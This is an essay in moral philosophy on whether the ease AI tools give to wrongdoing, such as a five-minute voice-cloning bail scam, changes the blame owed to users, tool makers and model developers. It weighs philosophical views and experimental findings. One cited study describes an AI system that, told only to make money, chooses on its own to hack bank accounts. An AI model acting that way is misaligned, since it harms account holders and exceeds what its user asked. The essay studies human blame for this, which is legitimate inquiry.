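# Does Ease of Use Change the Blame for Misusing AI Tools?

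## What the question asks, and one fraud committed in three ways

AI tools now let people copy a voice, put a real person's face on a sexual image or write working attack code when they could do none of this unaided. Fraud, sexual abuse and computer intrusion are all much older than these tools, which mainly reduce the skill and effort needed to commit them. The debate over blame for AI misuse is about whether someone who does serious wrong with hardly any effort deserves less blame than someone who worked at it, the same amount, or more, and whether the companies that made it easy share the blame.

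In an invented case, a father answers the phone and hears his grown daughter crying. She says the police have arrested her and she needs $10,000 for bail by evening. He sends the money, but his daughter was at work the whole time.

Suppose this fraud happened in one of three ways. In the first, Petra finds recordings of the daughter online, practises her voice for weeks and makes the call herself. In the second, Hugh, who is no good at imitating voices, hires a mimic who knows exactly what the call is for. In the third, Clara uploads a short clip of the daughter to an AI voice-cloning tool and has a usable copy in five minutes. The three cases differ only in effort. Petra, Hugh and Clara are all adults who know the story is false and want the money, and the family loses the same sum and suffers the same fright each time.

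Clara's version is common enough that the police have a name for it, the "distress" scam. Victims claimed losses of more than $5 million to voice-cloning scams of this kind in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The bureau linked $893 million in losses to AI overall, and the 22,364 AI-related complaints were only about 2% of all those the center received. The true share is probably higher, since many victims never learn that AI was involved. Click2Houston, in *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026), reported that a few seconds of audio from a social media video is enough to clone a voice. The FBI also points out that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, the period Petra and Hugh represent, but that good fakes are now easier to make and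 more widely available.

### Wrongness, harm, culpability, punishment and liability

People who argue about Clara can easily talk past each other, because "how bad was it?" has several meanings.

Wrongness belongs to the act. Lying to a frightened parent to get his money is the same wrong whoever imitates the voice. Harm is what the family suffers. If the bank freezes the transfer in time, the harm is limited to one terrible afternoon, but Clara's act is just as wrong.

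Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for a wrong, and it can vary independently of the other two. If the mimic in Hugh's version believed the call was a birthday joke that the daughter had agreed to, his performance would do the same damage to the father, yet he would deserve little blame for it, perhaps none. Criminal lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. A defendant who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances, while one who offers an excuse admits the wrong but denies the blame. Fraud is still wrong when it is easy, so if ease helps Clara at all, it works as an excuse, and probably only a partial one. Lawyers call a fact that lowers blame or punishment without deciding guilt a mitigating factor, and one that raises them an aggravating factor. The dispute is over whether ease is a mitigating factor, an aggravating factor, or neither.

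Much of that dispute depends on what philosophers call quality of will, the degree of concern or disregard for others that an act expresses. P. F. Strawson gave the standard illustration in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). A man who treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me as much as one who does it out of contempt, but I will feel a resentment toward the second man that I will not feel toward the first. On this view, blame depends on the attitude behind an injury, not just on how much it hurts.

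Strawson also sorted the pleas that people make when someone resents them. Some concern the injury, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative". Others concern the person, such as "he wasn't himself" or "he's only a child". The telephone case is designed to exclude both kinds, since Petra, Hugh and Clara are competent adults who knew what they were doing and weren't forced. Clara can only plead that it was so easy, and nothing quite like that appears among Strawson's examples. The closest plea is temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists temptation with coercion, manipulation and situational pressure as things that may reduce the blame we deserve, to the extent that they take away our freedom. That condition matters a great deal for Clara because a tool that makes fraud quick may put pressure on a person's will, or it may only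 remove an obstacle for someone who had already decided to commit it.

Saying that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour means only that it caused the wreck. The voice-cloning software is to blame for the father's loss in this sense, and so is the telephone, though nobody thinks the telephone did anything wrong. Deserving blame is also different from receiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that a criminal's partner may see that a scheme is wrong and still admire how skilfully he carried it out. Onlookers might well admire Petra in this way and not Clara, but that leaves open which of the two women deserves more blame.

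Culpability is only one of the things that determine an offender's punishment. Under section 63 of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, which applies in England and Wales, a court weighing the seriousness of an offence must consider the offender's culpability and, separately, any harm that the offence caused, might foreseeably have caused, or was intended to cause. Section 57 requires a court sentencing an adult to have regard to punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation, protection of the public and reparation to victims. So a judge could give Clara a longer sentence than Petra because a five-minute fraud is easy to copy and needs a stronger deterrent, and still think the two equally to blame. For the same reason, a sentencing rule that counts careful planning against an offender is at best indirect evidence about how planning affects blame.

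Liability, finally, is the legal duty to pay for harm. It belongs to tort, the branch of private law in which injured people sue those who wronged them, and deceit is a tort. The father would only have to show that his claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal case, and any money awarded would go to him. Petra, Hugh and Clara would each owe him the $10,000, no matter how much effort the fraud took.

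Someone can also be legally liable without being morally to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, about a farmer whose hayrick was in danger of catching fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned some cottages belonging to his neighbour. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable anyway, because the standard in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done. The difference between liability and blame matters more for companies than for Clara. If a company had to pay for a fraud committed with its product, that would not show that anyone there deserved blame, and a company that is not liable may still have behaved badly.

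### The four parts of ease

"Easy" also has several meanings. A tool makes an act easier when it reduces the skill, time, or money the act requires, or the exposure to other people who might object. Exposure here means having to let someone in on the plan who could say no, which is different from the risk of arrest.

| | Skill | Time | Money | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra (practises) | A good impression, learned from scratch | Weeks | Almost nothing | Almost none |
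| Hugh (hires a mimic) | None of his own | Some days to find the man | A fee | The mimic knows everything |
| Clara (clones the voice) | None | Five minutes | Little or nothing | No person to ask |

What the AI tool saved Clara depends on whom we compare her with. Compared with Petra, she needed less skill and time. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, explains the reduced need for skill: interfaces that work in ordinary language let people without technical expertise operate very complex models. Compared with Hugh, who needed no skill either, she saved money and some days, and above all she didn't have to talk to a mimic. The mimic might have refused, asked what the daughter had done to deserve it, demanded half the money, or gone to the police. Clara may have to confirm to a cloning service that she has permission to use the voice, but she can lie with a click, without facing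 anyone.

Petra avoided relying on an accomplice by spending weeks on the work herself, while Hugh avoided those weeks by trusting a stranger. Clara needed very little time and no accomplice, and that combination is new. An argument about ease therefore has to specify which of these differences it relies on. If it matters that nobody was there to object, Clara differs from Hugh but hardly at all from Petra. If the weeks in which a person could have reconsidered are what matter, Petra had them and carried on anyway.

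She got a voice from the tool in five minutes, but she still had to choose a family, find the clip, invent the arrest, listen to the father panic and collect the money. Those parts of the fraud were about as much trouble as they had always been.

The case holds constant two things that often accompany ease in real life, distance and scale. People who act through computers on strangers far away may feel less responsible for the results, a tendency that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) traces to how little of those results they see. But all three versions of the fraud happen over the telephone, so Clara is no further from the father than Petra is. Scale is also constant because each version involves one fraud. Outside the case, the FBI describes investment fraudsters who use AI to run thousands of conversations, each different enough to seem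 personal. Clara could ring fifty families by the weekend, which Petra, who laboriously learned one voice, could not. If Clara did, she would deserve more blame because she had committed fifty frauds, however easy each one was.

The case specifies what each of the three wanted at the moment of the call, but it deliberately leaves open what Clara would have done if cloning had not existed. She might have practised for weeks, like Petra, or quickly dropped the idea. Petra's weeks of work are good evidence of how determined she was, but Clara's five minutes are poor evidence either way. Anyone who thinks that blame depends on quality of will has to decide whether Clara's level of determination is part of what she deserves blame for, or only something we do not know about her.

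### The user, the tool maker and the model developer

Petra worked alone, Hugh had an accomplice, and Clara had one supplier or, more likely, two. Clara is the user, the person who does something with an AI tool. The tool maker is the company that builds and offers the app or service she used. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying AI model. Sometimes one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does by training the models behind ChatGPT and running the service. Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people with visual tasks, instead built its AI feature for describing pictures on a model that OpenAI had trained. In this example, Clara's app is like that one, with a small company selling the service and a larger one having trained the voice model inside it.

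The separation matters because the two companies know and control different things, though neither has heard of the father. The small company decides who can open an account, whether to check that a voice belongs to the person uploading it, and how to advertise. The larger one decides what the model can do and on what terms others may build on it.

Klenk writes that when generative AI contributes to an outcome, it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers (roughly, the tool makers here) and end-users. Philosophers of technology call an older form of this difficulty the problem of many hands. Their classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played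 a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The telephone fraud is different because Clara was trying to rob the father, whereas nobody at the Therac-25's manufacturer was trying to hurt patients. Clara is therefore plainly responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing supports this by noting that technology can shape what people do without determining it, but it remains unclear whether anyone else shares responsibility with her.

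### The possible answers

Four answers are worth testing. The first is that ease lowers the user's blame, because a wrong that takes five minutes may show weaker self-control or less ill will than one that takes weeks. The second is that ease leaves her blame unchanged, because Clara intended and did the same thing as Petra. The third, less obvious, is that ease raises her blame, for instance because someone who harms a family with so little effort, and could so easily have refrained, shows little regard for them. The fourth is that blame falls on those who made the wrong easy, whether the tool maker, the model developer, or both.

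The first three conflict with one another, at least about any single part of ease. The last is about different people, so one can combine it with any of the others. Someone can consistently hold that Clara is as much to blame as Petra and that the company that sold her the voice also did wrong, just as Hugh is no less to blame because his mimic deserves some blame too. The two judgements would conflict only if there were a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the company meant blaming Clara less.

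## The case that ease lowers the user's blame

Clara knew the daughter was safe, and she frightened the father anyway to get his money. Any reason to blame her less than Petra must therefore lie in how she came to do it. The tool may have taken away her chances to stop, tempted her too constantly, or looked too harmless for her to see how serious the fraud was.

### Lost chances to stop

Suppose Petra needed three weeks of evening practice to learn her impression. Every evening she had to decide to play the recordings again, and each time she could have thought of her own father, taken fright or got bored, and stopped. Clara had far fewer such moments. According to the argument from lost chances, a barrier makes a wrongdoer decide repeatedly, and each decision is a chance to reconsider, so a tool that removes the barrier removes those chances. By the time of the call, Petra had reconfirmed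 her intention about twenty times and Clara only a few, so Clara's intention was less settled. If blame depends on quality of will, and a settled plan to rob someone expresses more disregard for him than a passing one, Clara deserves less blame.

The argument has force for some kinds of AI misuse. A man who makes a fake sexual image of his former girlfriend and sends it to her friends a minute later has had no time to reconsider. If the image had taken a week to make, he would have had a week to change his mind.

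Clara's case fits less well because the tool supplied only the voice, and she had to carry out the rest of the fraud herself. The father's panic on the telephone was a better reason to stop than anything Petra met while practising, but Clara kept talking. Unlike Hugh, though, she never had to describe the plan aloud to a mimic, so she missed a good chance to hear how the fraud sounded.

Effort can also make people reluctant to abandon a plan. *Wronging past rights* reports two experiments (1,592 participants in total) on sunk costs, meaning time or money that can't be recovered. People were more willing to continue an immoral act that had become futile if it already had sunk costs. So by the fifteenth evening, Petra may be practising partly because she has already given up fourteen. If so, her persistence is weaker evidence of a settled will than it looks. Clara had put in almost no effort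 and could have dropped the idea without wasting anything.

Another problem with inferring a wavering will from a quick act is that most people seem to take quickness as a sign of certainty. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, and Nate decides only after long deliberation. When both men kept the money, participants thought Justin had the worse moral character. They also thought he was much surer of his choice (6.17 on a seven-point scale, against 2.33 for Nate), and this difference in perceived certainty statistically accounted for the difference in judged character.

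The second experiment, with 553 students, was about Pamela, a struggling mother. Her rich employer takes an unsettling interest in her son and offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Participants judged Pamela more harshly if she accepted after three seconds than after three days. They took a quick acceptance as a sign that she mostly wanted the money and a slow one as a sign that she was torn.

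Deciding quickly is different from acting quickly, though. Clara may have brooded for a month before she opened the app, and Petra may have made up her mind in three seconds before practising for three weeks. Critcher and colleagues also asked about character, and a person can have a bad character without deserving extra blame for a particular act. Still, their results count against treating a fast wrong as a half-hearted one. Clara would need other evidence that she was wavering, such as rage or an attempt to return the money the next morning, and the same evidence would help Petra.

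### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in the essays collected as *Punishment and Responsibility* that the law should excuse some people as a matter of fairness. He held that it is unfair to punish someone who lacked the normal capacities needed to obey the law, or a fair opportunity to use them, whatever that person morally deserves. "Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility" (2013), by David Brink and Dana Nelkin, applies a similar idea to blame itself, arguing that a wrongdoer is blameworthy only if she had the capacity and a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

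Brink later developed the view in a book, *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility*. According to Ferzan's review, Brink infers what responsibility requires from the excuses we accept, because we suspend blame when we excuse someone. To be responsible, a wrongdoer must be able to recognise that the act is wrong (cognitive competence) and to control herself accordingly (volitional competence). She also needs a situation that leaves her room to use those abilities, which is why a threat of violence can excuse a competent adult.

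An easy tool might shrink that room by tempting her all the time. Suppose a woman in debt has a voice-cloning app on her phone, and each day there is a one in a thousand chance that she gives in and uses it for fraud. Over a year, her chance of giving in at least once is about 31%. Another woman has the same debts and the same self-control, but she would need to find a human mimic, so she is seriously tempted only twice a year. With the same chance of giving in each time, her chance over the year is about 0.2%. If the first woman gives in, it seems hard to say that she is a much worse person than the second.

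She probably isn't, but the conclusion about blame doesn't follow. The 31% is the chance of doing wrong at some point in a year, whereas we blame people for particular acts. On the day of the call, the first woman's chance of holding back was 999 in 1,000, the same as the second woman's on either of her bad days. Constant availability makes it more likely that someone will do wrong at some point, but it doesn't make any single wrong harder to avoid. The exception would be a person whose resistance wears down, so that each refusal makes the next more difficult. The tool would then be damaging her volitional competence, and she would have at least a partial excuse. Nothing in Clara's story suggests that she was fighting an urge that wore her down.

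The source of the temptation also matters. A voice-cloning app tempts only people who have some wish to take a stranger's savings, and observers seem to hold that wish against them. *Most people do not “value the struggle”* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) compared people who felt an immoral temptation and overcame it with people who never felt it. One of its studies used scenarios built from participants' own examples of cases where overcoming temptation would seem more virtuous, yet between 72% and 75% of those who judged the scenarios found the tempted person less virtuous. Everyone in these scenarios resisted, so the study didn't test how far temptation excuses someone who gives in. But it suggests that "I was tempted" is an awkward defense, since it admits to the desire.

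Clara might answer that she was unlucky. Thirty years ago a woman exactly like her would have had no such app and would have died with a clean record. Philosophers call it moral luck when factors outside a person's control seem to affect how much blame she deserves. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* uses a fair-opportunity account to argue that luck threatens responsibility only if being responsible requires total control over what one does. If it requires only being capable of doing the right thing for the right reasons, luck and responsibility are compatible. Bad luck explains why Clara faced the choice, but she was still capable of choosing well.

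Hart's version of the principle concerns punishment, so it could in theory reduce Clara's sentence without reducing her blame. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, observes that people often say a fair sanction requires an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but rarely ask why. One plausible reason is that a penalty is a burden others choose to impose, and people ought to be able to plan their lives to avoid it. That reason doesn't apply easily to blame, which is a judgement about what someone did. It doesn't help Clara much with punishment either, because she could have avoided the penalty for fraud by not ringing the father, which was even easier than ringing him.

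### Tools that make a wrong look ordinary

People often judge how serious an act is from its surroundings. Hugh had to find a man willing to help with a crime, agree a price and trust him to keep quiet, and at each step he would have seen what sort of thing he was doing. A cloning app may have a cheerful logo and a free trial. If its makers present it as a game, or as a service like a photo filter, someone may use it without grasping how badly it can hurt people. Ignorance is one of the pleas on Strawson's list, and that user could make it.

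The plea does not lessen Clara's blame. She invented the arrest because she expected it to terrify the father into paying, so she understood what made her scheme wrong. Any box she had to tick about permission to use the voice would also have warned her that permission mattered.

In a contrasting invented case, the daughter's cousin Owen uses a prank-call app that lists "I've been arrested" in a menu between a pirate and a singing telegram. He picks it, plays the call to the father, and rings back ten minutes later to laugh about it. The father spends those ten minutes in terror. Owen never meant to take any money, and the menu encouraged him to think of the call as a joke. He deserves much less blame than Clara, mostly because of what he intended, but perhaps a little because of the menu.

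Two experiments are relevant to how observers treat people like Owen. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants decided how much to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. When the advice had been selfish, participants punished the behaviour less and saw the person as less responsible and the adviser as more responsible. A menu that recommends a cruel prank is somewhat like selfish advice, although it gives no reasons.

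The other study shows how much blame depends on whether the user chose the wrongdoing. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave groups of about fifty people different versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had told it to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100. When the user had only told it to make money and the system chose hacking on its own, the rating was 49.7. Typing the instruction was about equally easy in both versions. Ease alone did not obviously reduce the user's blame, but not having chosen the crime reduced it a good deal. Clara, who chose everything, resembles the user who asked for hacking.

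Owen's ignorance may still be his own fault. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, a set of experiments on wilful ignorance, starts from the idea that if someone could easily have found out what his act would do and didn't bother, this suggests he cared little about the people affected. His failure to find out is much weaker evidence of this if it would have taken a lot of time and effort, because he might have cared and still thought it was too much work.

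By this reasoning, ease counts against the user of an AI tool. Owen could have considered how the father would feel, or texted the daughter to ask whether the joke was a good idea, in less time than he took to set up the call. Somebody who makes a sexual image of a colleague on an app marketed as a bit of fun can find out whether she would mind by imagining her reaction for a few seconds. If he avoids the thought because he suspects the answer, his ignorance hardly excuses him. It excuses him more if he had no reason to wonder, or if the tool misled him, for example with a message that the person in the picture was computer-generated.

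A harder case is a competent adult who had every opportunity to see that an act was wrong but sincerely failed to. She seems fully blameworthy under Brink's fair-opportunity principle, since she had the abilities and the room to use them. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that the principle fails here because it cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. If Husak is right, a misleadingly innocent tool might lower a user's blame even though it left her abilities intact. This is the best version of the argument from presentation, but it applies only to users who really didn't know, and a fraudster who has to hide her identity from the victim will have difficulty claiming that she didn't.

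### Less ill will, or less evidence of it

Each of these excuses requires something besides ease, such as a wavering will, worn-down resistance or a sincere mistake. A more direct view is that doing little to bring about a harm shows less ill will than doing a lot. Experiments offer some support for this view.

In *The road to heaven is paved with effort*, Bigman and Tamir (2016) ran seven studies on how perceived effort changes moral judgement. In the first two, participants judged people who did wrong more harshly when they seemed to have put more effort into it. In the last six, participants judged people who did good more favourably when they seemed to have put in more effort. In one scenario, a man on a bus sees a woman drop her wallet. He either hands it back as she leaves or has to get off and run after her, and participants rated the man who ran as more moral. Bigman and Tamir's explanation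 is that effort indicates how important a goal is to someone. Perceived importance statistically explained the effect, even after they controlled for what participants thought the person intended.

That explanation comes from the fourth, fifth and sixth studies, which concerned good acts, as did the study showing that the effect did not depend on the outcome. The paper also found that effort makes judgements of wrongdoers harsher, but the explanation for this is extended from the studies of good acts. The extension is reasonable, and others have reached it separately. *Moral Dynamics*, by Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, describes earlier experiments by Jara-Ettinger and others in which participants compared several ways of doing the same wrong, such as stealing a wallet, and picked the one that took the most effort as the worst.

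Sosa and colleagues also turn the inference into a simple model. A person's utility *U* from an act is the reward *R* minus the cost *C*:

*U* = *R* − *C*

People choose acts that seem worth the effort, so someone who goes to great trouble to hurt another person probably expected a large reward from it. One model estimates that reward by adding up the person's effort, and makes blame proportional to the estimate. It counts only effort directed at the harm, so running in circles beforehand doesn't increase the blame. The model predicted people's judgements well in two experiments with animated figures, some of whom pushed others towards a fireball.

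None of this settles how much blame Clara deserves. If a survey found that people blame ugly thieves more than handsome ones, it would not follow that ugly thieves deserve more blame. Judgements about effort have a better basis, because effort is evidence of motive, but observers can infer too much from it. Kneer and Machery (2019) studied cases in which two people behave alike and one of them happens to cause harm. They traced the harsher verdicts on the unlucky person to what observers inferred about that person, not directly to the bad outcome. Anyone who knew that the two had acted with the same state of mind would have reason to drop the extra blame. Effort also affects moral judgements when there is no wrongdoing. *See me, judge me, pay me*, with 859 participants, confirmed that people think better of the morals of those who work harder at paid jobs, though its results for care work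 were mixed.

If people act only when the reward is worth the effort, as the model assumes, we can infer that Petra wanted the money at least enough to spend three weeks on it, and Clara at least enough to spend five minutes. Clara may have wanted it just as much as Petra did, but with the tool, she didn't have to show it.

Wanting money is not ill will, however, and quality of will depends on how much the father mattered to the caller. Call that *w*, where 0 means his suffering counts for nothing with her and 1 means it counts as much as her own. Let *G* be what the money is worth to her, *C* the burden of her effort and *H* the harm to him. A person who weighs these goes ahead only if *G* − *C* is greater than *wH*, so *w* must be less than (*G* − *C*)/*H*. Suppose the money is worth 10 to either woman, and the loss and fright together harm the father by 20. Then *w* is below 0.2 for Petra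 if the burden of her practice is 6, and below 0.5 for Clara if the burden of her effort is about 0.

This is the best case for leniency towards Clara, because she may care about the father more than Petra possibly could. But 0.5 is only the upper limit on Clara's *w*, which could easily be 0. Petra's limit also depends on how badly she needed the money. If it was worth 16 to her, perhaps because she was about to lose her home, her limit also rises to 0.5, and her extra effort shows desperation instead of contempt.

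An observer who knows nothing else about the two women can reasonably guess that Clara was less determined than Petra. Half-hearted people rarely practise an impression for three weeks, so they are probably more common among users of cloning tools. But that is a guess about a group. It is a reason to be cautious about calling Clara as ruthless as Petra before learning more about her, and it would no longer apply if the police found messages in which she laughed about the father's crying. Petra's three weeks of practice are evidence that could make her blame heavier. Without such evidence, Clara still bears the ordinary blame for a deliberate fraud, and blaming her less than that would require a separate excuse.

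## The case that ease leaves blame unchanged or raises it

Clara's plea is that robbing the father was easy. That is different from saying that doing the right thing was hard, which usually makes us blame people less. In *Difficulty & quality of will*, Hartford (2022) imagines that she has promised to go to a friend's piano recital and a snowstorm hits. If she stays at home, the friend will probably blame her less than if she had missed it on a clear evening, because the storm made the promise harder to keep.

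No outside obstacle, such as a storm, kept Clara from being honest. Her only duty to the father was to leave him alone, which takes no skill, time or money, and took none before voice cloning existed. The app made the fraud easier without making that duty any harder to meet.

An act can be easy to do but very hard to refuse, or the reverse. Hardly anyone blames a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint. Opening it is physically easy, so his excuse comes entirely from how hard it was to refuse when he might have been killed. A burglar who spends a month tunnelling into the same bank does something very hard, but that doesn't count in his favour, because he could have stayed at home.

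Hartford also discusses a case from the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein. A dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. Both parents fail him. The mother could have failed however much she cared, perhaps because she was trying too hard. The father knew how to do his task, so only his own unwillingness could stop him. Not making a phone call is like the father's task, but without the hard work. If Clara had tried her best not to ring, she couldn't have failed for lack of skill.

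### Whether temptation makes honesty harder

One reply is that honesty did become harder for Clara, because the app gave her more to gain from dishonesty. In the earlier example, the money was worth 10 to either woman and the burden of Petra's practice was 6. By staying honest, Petra would have given up a net gain of 4, and Clara would have given up 10. If people deserve less blame when honesty would have required a larger sacrifice, Clara seems to deserve less than Petra.

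But the difference of 6 is only the effort Petra would have needed to rob him. A burglar who walks past an open door also gives up more than one who walks past a locked door, yet few people would see that as a reason to blame him less if he stole. Needing the money badly might matter, but that would apply equally to Petra if she were desperate.

Hartford adds a condition that further limits when temptation can excuse someone. Suppose the evening of the recital is mild and she still finds it very hard to go, because making an effort for her friends bores her. That difficulty doesn't make staying at home more excusable, because it comes from not caring enough. So it matters why Clara found the money hard to resist. If she were about to be evicted, the difficulty would come from outside her. But if the money looked irresistible only because she hardly cared about a stranger's terror, the temptation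 came from the attitude we blame her for.

The standard Clara had to meet was also very low. Hartford points out that we expect far more of people close to us than of strangers. In the film *Force Majeure*, a father runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children at the table. His wife has reason to resent this, but she would have no such reason to resent a waiter who ran. We still expect strangers not to wish us ill. Clara only had to meet that minimum, and she didn't have to give up anything of her own to do so.

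### Difficulty and degrees of blame

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether someone is responsible at all. The literature on degrees of responsibility, and how difficulty bears on them, is smaller and more recent.

*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible only if they can recognise reasons and act on them. Coates and Swenson make this a matter of degree, so that the better someone can recognise and act on reasons, the more responsible she is. How responsive she is depends, roughly, on how different things would have had to be for her to see a good reason to stop and to act on it. Someone who would have stopped only with a policeman at his elbow was barely responsive to reasons, while someone who would have stopped after a moment's doubt was very responsive.

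This makes Clara harder to excuse. She had put five minutes into the fraud, and a warning on the screen or a $50 fee might have made her drop it. Under the argument from lost chances, that was a sign of a weak intention, and so a reason to blame her less. But by Coates and Swenson's measure, someone who would have stopped so readily was well able to stop, and so is more responsible. Petra had already put in fourteen evenings and may have been harder to stop.

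A fee is not a moral reason. But Fischer and Ravizza held that a person who can react to one good reason to do otherwise can react to others. If so, Clara's sensitivity to the fee suggests that she could also have acted on the father's distress. That is debatable, since some people respond readily to prices and hardly at all to other people's feelings.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that even fine-grained measures of responsiveness to reasons leave out how difficult an act is. Two people might respond to exactly the same reasons, one of them only after a terrible struggle. In her view, how much praise or blame someone deserves can depend partly on how difficult the required act was and how much sacrifice it involved. Morality required both women to refrain, and refraining was equally easy for them, so on this view they are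 equally to blame.

Others in the debate accept that difficulty matters but say that the quality of a person's reasons matters too, since two people may give in to the same difficulty for very different reasons. Their reasons would distinguish a Clara who stole to pay for her child's operation from a Clara who stole to pay for a holiday, but wouldn't distinguish either of them from a Petra with the same reason.

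On Hartford's own account, difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it makes us doubt that the person cared too little. By the same reasoning, difficulty can increase blame. She describes a wife who is usually afraid on the roads but rents a car and drives halfway across the country to cheat on her partner. The partner would rightly resent the affair more on learning this, because of how much the wife was prepared to go through for it. Petra's three weeks are like that drive, and this fits Bigman and Tamir's finding that people condemn a wrong more when it took effort.

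Hartford leaves open why effort has this effect. Effort may only help observers see a concern, or a lack of one, that was already there, in which case someone who could read minds would learn nothing from Petra's practice. But effort may also deepen an attitude. Hartford imagines a husband who nurses his wife through a long illness and perhaps comes to love her in a way he couldn't have otherwise. Similarly, after imitating the daughter's sobbing for twenty evenings, Petra may have stopped thinking of the father as someone who could be hurt. In that case her practice did more than reveal her attitude, and she really is worse than Clara by the time of the call.

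The most radical position is that difficulty has no bearing on how much praise or blame anyone deserves. Its defenders think observers use difficulty as an unreliable substitute for the things that do matter when they can't see them. They allow that difficulty can be relevant to the practice of praising and blaming, which has its own purposes. If they are right, Clara and Petra deserve the same blame whenever their motives and understanding are the same. We might still have reason to denounce Clara's fraud more strongly, because anyone who hears about it could easily copy it.

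Nobody in this debate thinks Clara is less to blame just because the fraud was easy. They disagree about whether Petra deserves extra blame, and on Coates and Swenson's measure, Clara may deserve it instead.

### Lucky people and better people

Clara was unlucky to live at a time when the app existed. In "Moral Luck", the philosopher Thomas Nagel treated luck in the situations a person faces as a distinct kind, now usually called circumstantial luck. He gave the example of an officer in a Nazi concentration camp who might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived quietly in Argentina, might have become a camp officer if he had stayed. We condemn the officer but not the emigrant, though the only difference between them may be a business trip.

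Suppose that in every generation, 2 adults in 1,000 would commit telephone fraud if it took weeks of practice, and 30 would if it took five minutes. When the app arrives, 28 more adults in every 1,000 commit fraud, though no one's character has changed. The corresponding 28 in the previous generation had clean records, but they weren't better people. Hartford similarly says that the wife in her example deserves less credit for staying faithful if the affair would have meant that long and frightening drive. People also deserve little credit for staying honest when fraud took weeks of practice.

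If luck can't affect blame, Clara is no more to blame than the 28 who never had the chance. It makes more sense to think worse of the 28 than to excuse Clara, because the reason for treating them alike is that they were all equally willing to rob a stranger, and that willingness is a fault. Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who rejects moral luck, separates what someone is to blame *for* from how much she is to blame. Clara is to blame for a fraud and the 28 are not, yet they may be equally to blame. The difficulty with this view is that people who have done nothing can be heavily to blame. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to accept that luck can affect blame, and then Clara is more to blame than the others because she actually committed the fraud.

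Philosophers still disagree about whether moral luck exists. In *Moral Principles*, Nyman challenges those who deny it by pointing out that the principles of praise and blame are beyond anyone's control, yet clearly affect how responsible people are. Deniers have to find a relevant difference between those principles and other things beyond a person's control, such as the invention of a voice-cloning app. But ease of use does not reduce Clara's blame on either side of that dispute.

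Someone who uses an app to terrify a stranger for money might deserve less blame if the app created her willingness to do it rather than revealing it. People who never came across such an app might then really have been better than she was. Otherwise, she is at least someone who will do this when it is convenient.

### Thin excuses and trivial motives

The argument that ease raises Clara's blame often begins with how easily she could have stopped. She could have closed the app at any moment and lost nothing. She doesn't have even a poor excuse like Petra's, that she had gone too far to turn back, or Hugh's, that the mimic was waiting for his money.

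However, a person with no excuse only deserves the full blame. If a deliberate fraud deserves 100 units of blame and Petra's bad excuse removes 5, Clara deserves 100, not 105. She deserves more blame than Petra, but the ease of the fraud did not add to her blame.

Trivial motives give a better argument. In the earlier model, the upper limit on *w*, the weight a wrongdoer gives to the victim, was gain minus effort, divided by harm. Suppose a bored man on a train makes a fake sexual image of a colleague to amuse a friend. If the amusement is worth 1 to him, the effort is 0 and the harm to her is 20, then *w* is below 0.05, whereas for Petra the limit was 0.2. He wouldn't have made the image if it had required an effort of 6. Easy tools let people do serious harm for reasons that would once have been too weak to move them, and someone who does serious harm for so little gives the victim almost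 no weight.

He is more to blame because his motive was trivial. The tool only made it possible for such a weak motive to lead him to act. This argument doesn't apply to Clara, because she had a strong motive.

The man on the train also has less excuse than Clara because he could have asked, in just as few words, for a picture of an adult who doesn't exist. Someone who faked such images with scissors or editing software had to start from photographs of real people, so the tool has made a harmless alternative as easy as the harmful one. When the right thing gets easier, failing to do it is harder to explain except by a lack of concern. Hartford gives the example of recycling. Someone who would have to cycle 30 kilometres to the nearest depot may care enough and still not go, but that is much harder to believe of someone who could recycle with little effort. Clara had no comparable alternative,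 because the app offered no honest way to get $10,000 from the father.

### One person, many victims

Fifty frauds deserve more blame than one, but automation makes it less obvious how to count them. Suppose Clara connects her cloned voices to software that calls 2,000 families overnight, and 20 of them pay. She made one decision and never heard any of the fathers panic.

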